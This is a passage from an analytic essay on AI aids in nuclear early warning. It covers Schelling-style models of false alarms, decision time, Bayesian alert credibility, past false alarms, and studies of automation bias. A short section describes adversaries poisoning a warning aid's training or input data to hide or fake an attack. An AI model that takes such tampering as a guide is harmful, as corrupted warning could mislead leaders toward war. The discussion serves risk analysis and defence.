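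Suppose both sides already operate at a detection rate of 0.9 with a b of 2 percent, and AI only reduces false alarms, lowering b to 0.5 percent. Raising detection above 0.9 is still not worthwhile for either side, so neither changes its setting. The chance that at least one side attacks falls from 18.7 to 16.2 percent.

In this case, the risk falls to 17.5 percent even if only A has the improvement. A's value rises from 0.813 to 0.824 and B's rises to 0.826, so B gains slightly more than A despite not having the aid. Schelling suggested that the richer of two rivals might prefer to pay for improvements to the other's alert system, and these results show how that could be in its own interest.

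For two identical rivals with a fixed baseline, the overall risk depends only on the final value of b. An aid reduces the risk if it removes more false-alarm attacks at the old setting than the two sides then add by becoming more sensitive. Suppose the old system has an unavoidable b of 1 percent at a detection rate of 50 percent, and the aid cuts this to zero. If each further percentage point of detection, up to 90 percent, adds 0.05 percentage points to b, both sides move to 90 percent, b ends at 2 percent and the risk rises. If each point adds 0.02 instead, both sides still move to 90 percent, but b ends at 0.8 percent and the risk falls.

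The US missile-tracking software mentioned earlier, which aims to reduce false tracks, looks like the helpful kind of aid. Whether it would help depends on how operators use the improvement. They could keep the same detection rate and have fewer false alarms, or they could give up some of that reduction to look for fainter signals.

Schelling warned that improvements in warning would be "perverse" if they raised the marginal cost of detection, but he gave no derivation. If marginal cost means the price defined above, his own condition implies the opposite. A side adds detection until the price reaches the most it will accept, so a higher price makes it stop sooner.

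The argument is clearest for two identical rivals with a single stable equilibrium and attack probabilities below one half. Suppose both adopt a system that has a lower b at every detection rate, but in which extra detection adds more to b at their old setting. The lower b makes each side less afraid of the other, and the larger increase in b discourages each from seeking more detection, so both choose a lower d. Their b then falls both because the new curve is lower and because they have moved down it. In this case, a better system can backfire only if extra detection adds less to b than it did before. That change isn't always harmful, though, as the 0.02 example shows.

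Schelling's concern might still apply when only one side changes its system. If detection has a greater downside for A and A responds by lowering its detection rate, a mistaken attack by B is more likely to succeed. B may then accept a greater risk of attacking by mistake.

### Calm periods, crises and vulnerable forces

Good behaviour in peacetime would be weak evidence that an aid is safe. Take the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma example, but with a baseline chance of attack of 1 percent. Each side would then accept only about 0.014 percentage points of added false-alarm risk for each percentage point of added detection. The aid adds 0.05 points, so both sides leave the detection probability at 0.5 and the aid adds no risk. They begin to raise it when the baseline passes about 3.5 percent. At 4 percent both set it to 0.9, and the chance that at least one side attacks is 11.5 percent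 instead of 7.8 percent. Years of operation at the lower setting would give no direct experience of false alarms at the higher one.

Tools that find an opponent's missiles would push in the same direction. With the baseline at 8 percent and h at 0.4, detection is worth 0.044, so neither side uses the aid's extra sensitivity. If AI trackers raise h to 0.8, both sides do. A government that assesses its warning aid and its tracking aid separately could miss this effect.

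States would also use the same detector differently. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that US officials worried most about false positives, or warnings of an attack that is not happening. Chinese officials worried more about false negatives, in which their early-warning system would miss a sudden attack capable of disarming them.

The model reproduces this difference if one side's forces are more vulnerable. Suppose both sides have the same aid, but A's forces are more secure. In a surprise attack by B, B would gain 0.3 and A would lose 0.3. In a surprise attack by A, A would gain 0.8 and B would lose 0.8. Detection is then worth 0.044 to A and 0.085 to B. A leaves its system at 0.5, B turns its own up to 0.9, and the chance that at least one side attacks rises from 15.4 to 17.1 percent. A therefore has a reason to want B's forces to be harder to destroy, since B would then have less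 need for a sensitive warning system.

A third nuclear power makes it harder for two rivals to become less sensitive to signs of attack from each other, because each must also watch for an attack from elsewhere. Schelling describes a similar problem, in which two armed watchmen patrol the same building in the dark. Both would be safer if they agreed to be less quick to shoot, but each also has to consider that the figure ahead may be a burglar.

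### Attackers who expect to be detected

The worked example keeps the baseline chance of attack at 8 percent however good the warning systems are. This is a large omission, because part of that chance may come from leaders who would attack on purpose if they expected to get away with it, and better detection would deter some of them.

The first-strike threshold from the previous section shows the size of the incentive. For two identical sides with warning systems, waiting is better than a deliberate attack as long as P is below 1 − h(1 − d). When both sides adopt the aid and d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this threshold rises from 60 to 92 percent. If adoption also lowered each side's baseline from 8 to about 6.1 percent, it would cancel the increase in risk from false alarms. A fairly modest deterrent effect could therefore reverse the result in the table. The model takes the baseline as given,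 so it cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be.

The same issue limits the most radical remedy in Schelling's chapter. If two rivals have equal baselines and must adopt identical systems, the best bargain for both is to have no warning system, since neither can then attack because of a false alarm. Wilson notes that strategists at RAND, who wanted bombers to react within minutes, believed the opposite. Schelling saw that the bargain fails when h is above 1, because a surprise attack would then be worth more than peace and only the chance of detection would stop each side from launching one.

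The closest modern result comes from work on cyberattacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers, each of whom weighs the benefit of attacking against the chance of retaliation. Because the defender sees a noisy signal of whether an attack has occurred and who was responsible, it may miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

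In one model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided this does not affect how easily the defender can identify the attacker. But deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or pursues too much certainty about who was responsible. A defender that cannot commit in advance to a retaliation policy may even be worse off with strictly better information.

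Attackers in this model also affect one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become bolder. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence exploited this kind of suspicion in 2018 when it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

Some of this applies only loosely to nuclear warning, because a missile's track usually shows where it came from. Identifying the culprit would matter more if someone interfered with a warning network during a crisis. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, the Pentagon first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its computers, but Baliga and colleagues recount that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

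In both models, fewer false alarms make both sides safer, other things being equal. The models differ on the effect of extra detection because it can deter attackers in Baliga and colleagues' model, while Schelling's fixed baseline rules that out. The case for AI early-warning aids that remove false alarms is therefore stronger than the case for aids that catch more attacks, at least when operators leave the sensitivity unchanged.

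Later theorists extended Schelling's work. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes a model by Barry Nalebuff in which a crisis raises each side's estimate of how likely the other is to strike, until the estimates reach an equilibrium. O'Neill's own model is meant to measure the danger of war through a false alarm, and it considers a defender who must decide when to mobilise on uncertain warning.

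No published model appears to add an AI advisor to the warning game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* combines AI with pre-emption, but its states are racing to build a general AI that would let the winner dominate the loser, and it doesn't include warning systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that evidence on AI's effects is at best only beginning to emerge, and that awareness of the risks might make decision-makers more careful about using algorithms in early warning. In the worked example, a careful government would install the aid and leave it at 0.5, even though the rival's aid and its own fear of surprise both gave it reasons to go higher.

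## Whether AI gives leaders more time or less

Schelling's warning game leaves out time. In practice, a warning may arrive when missiles are already in flight, and a leader who wants to fire back before they land has only minutes to decide whether the warning is true. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Critics expect AI to speed up both sides' preparations to strike and leave leaders less time to think.

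### From launch to impact

A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how satellites detect a launch within minutes and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Officers at several command posts compare their information. If the threat looks real, they bring in more senior people and finally the president, who can choose from prepared plans and send an order.

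Two figures give a rough idea of how much time this leaves. The radars that the United States installed in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012). A 1975 RAND report (National Security Archive, 2019) found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The table combines these figures for an attack from Russia. Newer radars may confirm an attack sooner.

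| Minutes after launch | Step | What AI could speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First few | Satellites detect the launch | Telling rocket motors from other heat sources |
| About 15 | Radars confirm it | Nothing until the missiles come into view |
| 15 to 23 | Officers assess the attack; the president confers and decides | Checking sensors, combining reports, setting out options |
| 23 to 30 | Crews receive the order and launch; their missiles fly clear | Very little |
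| 30 | Warheads land | Nothing |

On these figures, there are about eight minutes between radar confirmation and the last moment when an order would still be useful. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best.

An AI aid could save part of those eight minutes. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, found that in the most urgent cases a president would probably learn about the attack over a voice or video call, without visual aids like those officials use to follow a hurricane. The Air Force was developing a tool to fill this gap. A clear, current display might save a minute or two of explanation.

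Acting on the satellite data without waiting for the radars would save much more time, perhaps ten minutes or more. A government that trusted its AI enough might be tempted to do this, but it would lose an independent check.

The half-hour timeline is also the extreme case. Chambers and colleagues think a president is more likely to face a nuclear decision after an opponent has used a few weapons in a regional war. The pressure would then build over hours or days, and software that helped staff understand the situation could be useful even if it saved no time.

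### What an alert is worth

An alert from a very accurate aid can still be far more likely to be false than true. Suppose an aid detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alert in one of every 10,000 eight-hour watches without an attack, or about once in nine years. In calm times, the chance of an attack during a given watch might be one in a million. Over a million watches, the aid would give about one true alert and 100 false ones, so each alert would have about a 1 percent chance of being real.

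In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in a hundred per watch. In a million such watches, there would be 10,000 attacks, and the aid would give 9,900 true alerts and 99 false ones. An alert would then be 99 percent likely to be real, even though the aid is no more accurate than before.

Both results come from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the chance of an attack before the alert, known as the prior, d the detection rate and f the chance of a false alert when there is no attack, then

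chance that the attack is real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Unlike b in the previous section, f includes false alerts that officers dismiss.

An aid is therefore safest in calm times, when officers have good reason to doubt it, and most persuasive in a crisis. US analysts already reason this way to some extent. According to Chambers and colleagues, these analysts consider the international situation when judging whether a warning is false.

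If the crisis figures are right, a leader should believe the alert. But a frightened leader might put the prior at one in a hundred when it is really one in 10,000. The chance that the attack is real would then be only about 50 percent. The false-alert rate could also be wrong. Chatham House points out that there is little data from nuclear crises for training AI, so a rate measured in peacetime may not hold when forces are moving and someone may be jamming sensors. If the rate rises to one in a hundred watches, the chance is about 50 percent even if the prior really is one in a hundred. A leader who gets both figures wrong would believe the chance is 99 percent when it is about 1 percent.

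An aid that reports only a final probability makes it harder to notice when the same evidence has been counted twice. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, imagine an official who hears from an AI system that a launch is 94 percent probable and cannot reconstruct its reasoning. If the system had already raised its estimate because of the crisis, an official who raised it again for that reason would be counting the crisis twice.

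A second sensor helps, though less in a crisis than one might expect. Suppose a radar also detects 99 percent of real attacks, reports a false attack in 1 percent of watches, and makes its errors independently of the AI aid. The table shows the chance that an attack is real after the aid gives an alert.

| | Before the radar reports | Radar shows an attack | Radar shows nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
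| Calm (prior of one in a million) | 1% | 49% | 0.01% |
| Crisis (prior of one in a hundred) | 99% | 99.99% | 50% |

In calm times, an alert is almost certainly false if a radar shows nothing. In the crisis, the same radar reading leaves an even chance that the attack is real, and the president would need several independent radars showing nothing to be confident that the alert was false.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

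US officers have had a lot of practice dismissing warnings. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Four alarms went on to a higher-level conference, but none reached the level that would have included the president.

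The most alarming of the four came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to another posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is as long as the whole decision window in the timeline above.

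However, radar sites were detecting nothing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that tensions with Moscow were low, so there was some scepticism from the start. Within months the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the people receiving the same alarm would have been more anxious.

An AI aid could have exposed this error in seconds if it had traced every missile on the screen back to a sensor. If it had received only the processed picture, it might have made matters worse, because the simulation was meant to look like a real attack.

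On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing zeros with 2s in NORAD's messages about the number of missiles launched. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon rejected the data because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different figures. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

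Software without AI could easily have found these contradictions. NORAD later added ordinary error checks and changed its message format. GAO, the congressional auditor, judged both the November and June failures preventable in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) gives the date as 3 June 1980. A faster comparison of the sensors would have been valuable in this case.

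In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five US missile launches. Nazir and Imtiaz write that the alert had the system's highest confidence level. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was false and reported a malfunction. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested.

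A modern image classifier might have recognised the sunlight if its training data had included similar reflections. A new satellite system might have had no such data, and the classifier could then have been just as confident as the old software. A language model could have produced Petrov's argument about the five missiles. But an attacker might use only a few missiles, for instance to kill the leadership, which Chambers and colleagues consider the most worrying threat for decision time. An aid that had learned to dismiss small attacks would dismiss that one too.

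AI might have helped more with two lesser-known alarms. In October 1979, a rocket body falling out of orbit registered on radar as a submarine-launched missile. NORAD also tracked objects in space, so an aid could have matched the radar signal to the rocket body. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and early data on one of them suggested it might be heading for the United States. Because the missile was real, an aid would have needed to predict its path better or have information about the exercise.

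Chambers and colleagues note that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before a president had to make a decision. This is good evidence of how the system performs under the conditions it has faced. But Scott Sagan, who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers or worse, if the warnings had come during serious tensions or Soviet missile tests.

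### Launching or waiting

A president who believes an attack is probably real still has to decide whether to launch before the warheads land. Launching on warning saves missiles that the attack would destroy in their silos. But if the warning is false, the launch starts a nuclear war, and nobody can recall the missiles.

As an illustration, let V be the value of firing the threatened missiles in a real attack, compared with waiting, and let C be the cost of a mistaken war. If q is the chance that the attack is real, launching is the better choice only when

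qV > (1 − q)C

In the crisis example, the odds are 100 to 1 that the alert is true, so launching makes sense only if V is more than a hundredth of C. In the calm example, V would have to be about a hundred times C.

For the United States, the benefit of launching before incoming warheads land is probably small. Wright calculated in 2015 that the country could retaliate with 1,500 warheads if it launched its land-based missiles in time, and with 1,050 from submarines if it did not. Launching early doesn't stop the incoming warheads. William Odom, a White House official, objected in 1979 that missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos". Chambers and colleagues think the president would face serious pressure to launch only if a massive strike seemed likely to succeed, or if the president feared losing the ability to send orders.

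The possibility of a prompt launch may still deter an attack. The Reagan administration directed that the United States should not rely on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. Chambers and colleagues accept this argument and recommend keeping the option. Wright doubts that it adds much to deterrence, since 1,050 warheads are already a terrible threat. Paul Nitze, a veteran US official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The Bayes calculation also makes an alert most convincing in such a crisis.

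A state whose weapons are easy to destroy has more reason to launch. If V is a hundredth of C, an alert from the aid in the example justifies launching only if the prior is at least about one in a hundred. If V is half of C, a prior of about one in 5,000 is enough. An aid that is fairly safe for the United States to use could therefore be dangerous in a country with a few exposed missiles.

### Where the saved minutes go

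Earlier technology provides a partial test of the claim that faster warning gives leaders more time to think. In the early 1970s, the United States deployed satellites that detected missile launches by their heat, raising warning time from about 15 minutes to between 25 and 30. According to the National Security Archive's 2019 account, launching on warning then became more firmly established in policy discussions and training, even though a president could have used the extra minutes to deliberate. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising it "a hundred times". By the end of the decade, the US war plan included a version of it as an option. Blair has argued that better warning systems also made launch on warning central to Soviet strategy.

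Both militaries used better warning to prepare for faster launches. But better warning also helped during the false alarms of June 1980, when early-warning satellites were among the sensors that showed no attack. AI could also give officers better grounds to reject a false alarm while making a prompt launch look more practical.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, properly used, can give decision-makers more time in a crisis. This is most plausible when the aid does work that people must finish before they can deliberate, such as checking a sensor or explaining a plan. Leaders lose that time if commanders use it to demand an earlier decision, or if the president feels obliged to act as soon as a high-confidence assessment appears.

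Planning raises a different problem, because when one side plans faster, the other can have less time. Warrior Maven reports that Cotton has said AI could help staff give the president options in minutes instead of hours. This could make a decision safer if it gave the president a more limited response when only prepared plans would otherwise be available.

AI that gives one country's leaders more time may leave its opponent with less. In a hypothetical example, country B needs two hours to move its missiles out of their bases and believes that country A needs three hours to plan a strike on them. B therefore has an hour to find out whether A is preparing to attack. If AI cuts A's planning time to 30 minutes, B can no longer wait for evidence. It has to move its missiles at the first sign of trouble or get ready to launch them on warning. Either step would look threatening to A, even though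 A may have adopted the software only to give its own president more time.

Chambers and colleagues recommend getting better at recognizing the signs that come before an attack, such as unusual preparations by an opponent's forces. AI could help analysts notice these signs hours ahead, which would gain leaders far more time than AI could after a launch. But preparations are weaker evidence of an attack than missiles in flight, and early warning also gives a government time to strike first. During the Cold War, senior US commanders wanted an option to strike first if they learned of an impending Soviet attack.

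Nazir and Imtiaz favour systems that slow down automatically when their data looks anomalous. But a real attack might also look anomalous, especially if the attacker had interfered with the sensors. A government would then lose some of its missiles during the delay, which it can tolerate only if enough others would survive.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy, preferred to rely on missiles that could survive an attack. In 1962 he rejected a plan for early-warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

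## How much weight leaders give to a machine's advice

A false alert from an AI aid leads to war only if an officer passes it on, advisers believe it and a leader acts on it. The chance that a side attacks because of a false alarm (b in Schelling's warning game) therefore depends on the people as well as the software, and testing the software alone is not enough to measure it.

### What a human check adds

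Take the aid from the previous section, which detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alert in one of every 10,000 eight-hour watches. Suppose an officer now reviews each alert. Working from separate evidence, the officer confirms 80 percent of real alerts and wrongly confirms 10 percent of false ones. But on some share of alerts, w, the officer simply goes along with the machine. If f is the aid's false-alert rate and e is the officer's own error rate on false alerts, the two together produce false alarms at a rate of

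f × [w + (1 − w)e]

The table gives the results for these invented numbers.

| How often the officer defers | Real attacks the pair catches | Average time between confirmed false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 79% | 91 years |
| Half the time | 89% | 17 years |
| Always | 99% | 9 years |

An officer who never defers to the machine removes nine out of ten false alerts, while one who defers half the time removes fewer than half. The officer who defers also rejects fewer real alerts. In Schelling's terms, a more trusting officer makes the warning system more sensitive, which raises both d and b even if the software is unchanged.

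An officer who doesn't defer to the aid may also fail to provide an independent check. If the aid mistakes sunlit clouds for rocket motors, the officer may make the same mistake when looking at the same image. The officer's average error rate therefore matters less than the officer's error rate on images that have misled the aid, which could be much higher.

A president who hears that the aid and the watch officer agree may count one opinion twice, because the report is the same whether the officer judged the alert independently or deferred to the aid. In calm times, an alert from this aid has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If an officer who never defers confirms it, the chance rises to about 7 percent. If the officer defers half the time, it rises to only 1.6 percent, and if the officer always defers, it stays at about 1 percent.

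### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

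Better software may lead people to make more errors by trusting it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A good warning aid might run for years without a noticeable mistake, so its operators would have little reason to keep checking it.

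People can trust a machine's advice too much, which researchers call automation bias, or reject advice that deserves trust, which they call algorithm aversion. Air defence has examples of both. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

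In a nuclear crisis, trusting a decision aid too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. For example, a frightened leader might dismiss an aid's correct report that an alarm is false and start a war.

Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little, and finally, with experience, adjust their expectations to its performance. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability because automation bias is most likely then, and militaries may rely too much on warning software or take risks based on AI surveillance. His example of the second stage, the "trust gap", is the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. In missile warning, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm.

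Horowitz calls this model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. An accident could also turn a military against a technology it had already adopted. He suggests that a small trust gap might even be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

Nuclear warning officers may find it hard to learn how much to trust an AI aid. A doctor who uses AI to read scans can find out within months whether it was right. Warning officers can learn from false alarms, but they have never seen a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn from experience how well the aid would detect one.

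### Experiments with advisers, civilians and soldiers

The experiment closest to a nuclear crisis is a tabletop exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Players acted as national security advisers during a crisis involving four fictional countries (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*). Successive rounds expanded AI's role in nuclear command, first to merging data streams, then to decision support and finally to targeting. In one round, an adversary attacked the decision aid.

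Players trusted human sources more than machine sources. They accepted a tool for limiting casualties fairly readily but were much more divided over one that analysed the risk of escalation. Some were willing to leave the AI systems on during the crisis to see how well they performed, but were not comfortable using them. It may be difficult to leave a system on without being influenced by it, since a warning on a screen can affect even people who have decided to ignore it.

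Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of this gap in confidence. They also included AI researchers among the players, and they think the results would probably have been very different if all the players had been decision-makers who knew little about AI. The exercise therefore shows that well-advised players can be sceptical, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary cabinet would react.

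Horowitz and Kahn measured behaviour, but in members of the public rather than national security staff. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

Participants who received advice switched their answers 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident. But participants had identified only about 53 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good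 reason to take advice, so not all of this switching was due to bias.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they were told that an adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the civilians.

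If the cadets' figure held for missile warning, a human check would stop about 11 out of 12 false alerts. However, the figure leaves out cases in which cadets made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. There were probably many such cases, since cadets misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft in practice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. This comparison looks unsound. They count a participant as following advice only if the participant changed their answer, and their totals roughly match what they would get by including every easy round with AI advice. So many participants who "rejected" correct advice had probably already chosen the right answer.

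The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study cannot establish this. More of them were studying science or engineering, and they took the test three years later. Background in AI also did not predict who followed bad advice once the researchers controlled for other differences. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

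*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments that used a close copy of a real AI targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier posted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this distrust.

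Senior US officers also say their trust has limits. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI system used in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." These are stated attitudes, and the same officers might behave differently if they had only a few minutes to decide.

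If distrust grows with the expected harm, as it did in the Israeli experiments, leaders would probably be very wary of AI advice to use nuclear weapons. They might be less wary of an AI assessment that a rival's missiles were moving, because it isn't a recommendation to kill anyone. In all of these studies, participants knew which advice came from a machine. In the earlier example of the mislabelled trucks, the president's advisers didn't know that the judgment came from software, so they had no chance to discount it.

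### Probabilities without reasons

An aid is opaque if its users cannot trace how it reached its output. Suppose two aids each put the chance of an attack at 90 percent. One bases its estimate on an infrared detection and two radar tracks, the other on troop movements and official statements that resemble those before past wars. An official who knew this could check the first estimate with the radar stations and the second with a regional specialist, but an official who sees only the number can do little except accept or reject it.

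Players in the tabletop exercise pointed out that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt human intelligence but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Some cautioned that people may also overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. But a human source can answer questions, and the answers may reveal that a confident report rests on a rumour.

"Explainable AI" may help leaders less than they expect. Wehsener and colleagues found that technical specialists use the term for methods that make a model's workings easier to inspect, while policymakers often mean that an expert can tell them how the model reached its conclusion. The two groups could agree in peacetime that a system must be explainable, then discover during a crisis that they meant different things.

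Explanations can also persuade people to accept bad advice. The Israeli researchers report that their explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation and less aversion to the advice. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An explanation helps most when it directs the user to evidence that someone else can check.

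How officials use the aid also matters. One technical expert in the exercise distinguished between using an algorithm to generate hypotheses and using it to verify them. The same software could be used for either purpose. If an aid's output suggests that a rival is preparing to attack, analysts can treat this as a hypothesis and look for separate evidence. But if they already suspect an attack and use the aid to confirm it, they may stop looking for other evidence once its output matches their suspicion.

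### Poisoned data and fabricated evidence

An opponent could also use data poisoning, which means corrupting the data used to train the aid, or the data it later receives, so that it makes mistakes. Players in the exercise worried about this most when leaders relied on a single system that merged several streams of data. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but were unsure whether this was technically possible.

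A nuclear power would have little reason to make its rival see a false attack, since the rival might respond with a real one. It would have more reason to hide a real attack or to make the rival doubt its own warning system. A third party that wanted the two to fight might plant a false attack.

Suspicion of tampering can make an aid's alerts much less credible, even if no one has tampered with it. In the crisis example from the previous section, where the chance of an attack is one in a hundred per watch, an alert is 99 percent likely to be real. If officials see a 1 percent chance that someone has tampered with the aid so that it will give a false alert during this watch, that likelihood falls to about 50 percent. An attacker could therefore make a rival hesitate by leaking a convincing but false claim to have broken into the system.

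Fabricated media could mislead people in the same way. Leaders might believe a fake recording of an enemy general ordering a launch and respond to it. Once they had learned to expect fakes, they might dismiss a real recording. The advantage that deceivers gain from such doubt is usually called the "liar's dividend". Wehsener and colleagues apply the term to attackers who poison data, and warn that the result could be either paralysis or inadvertent escalation.

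Paralysis is most dangerous for a country with a few exposed missiles, because its leaders cannot safely wait for better evidence. If they no longer trust their warning system, they may give local commanders advance authority to launch or decide to act on weaker signs of an attack.

### Is human misuse the main danger?

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, not from the technology itself. Kahn contends that simply putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control can even make matters worse. For example, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

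Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, also considers humans the biggest danger and draws on a wargame about cyberweapons. Players on the brink of nuclear war received a tool for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. The game materials made clear that the tool's effects were uncertain, but players ignored this because they hoped to escape a situation with no good options. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were more likely to use the tool and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. An AI forecast that seemed to offer an easy way out might tempt leaders in the same way.

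One reply is that many failures begin long before anyone uses the system. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces acquire software, often from contractors and with limited input from the people who will use it. An officer who misreads a confusing display makes a human error, but a better design might have prevented it. Schneider acknowledges part of this, noting that developers design many AI agents to inspire confidence and that these agents understate their uncertainty.

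Organisations can also let a known weakness lead to an accident. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that major disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the Fukushima nuclear accident owed at least as much to social and organisational factors as to technical ones. Kahn and colleagues point out that the military could issue standing orders to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies. It would then rely on the system too much even if every operator followed the rules.

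If misuse is the problem, training is the natural remedy, and the cadets' results give some reason for optimism. But Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds of their test. In the harder rounds, they completely hid one of the aircraft's identifying features, so participants could not check whether the advice was right. A leader deciding whether a rival's mobilisation is a bluff is in much the same position, and training would not supply the missing evidence.

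## Brinkmanship when AI estimates the opponent's resolve

Leaders may have to decide how hard to press a rival without knowing whether it is bluffing. In October 1962, President Kennedy did not know how much danger the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept to keep nuclear missiles in Cuba. An AI aid could estimate when a rival would back down by comparing its messages, speeches and troop movements with its past behaviour. Models of brinkmanship show how leaders might use such an estimate, and in some models a better estimate makes war more likely.

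### Threats that leave something to chance

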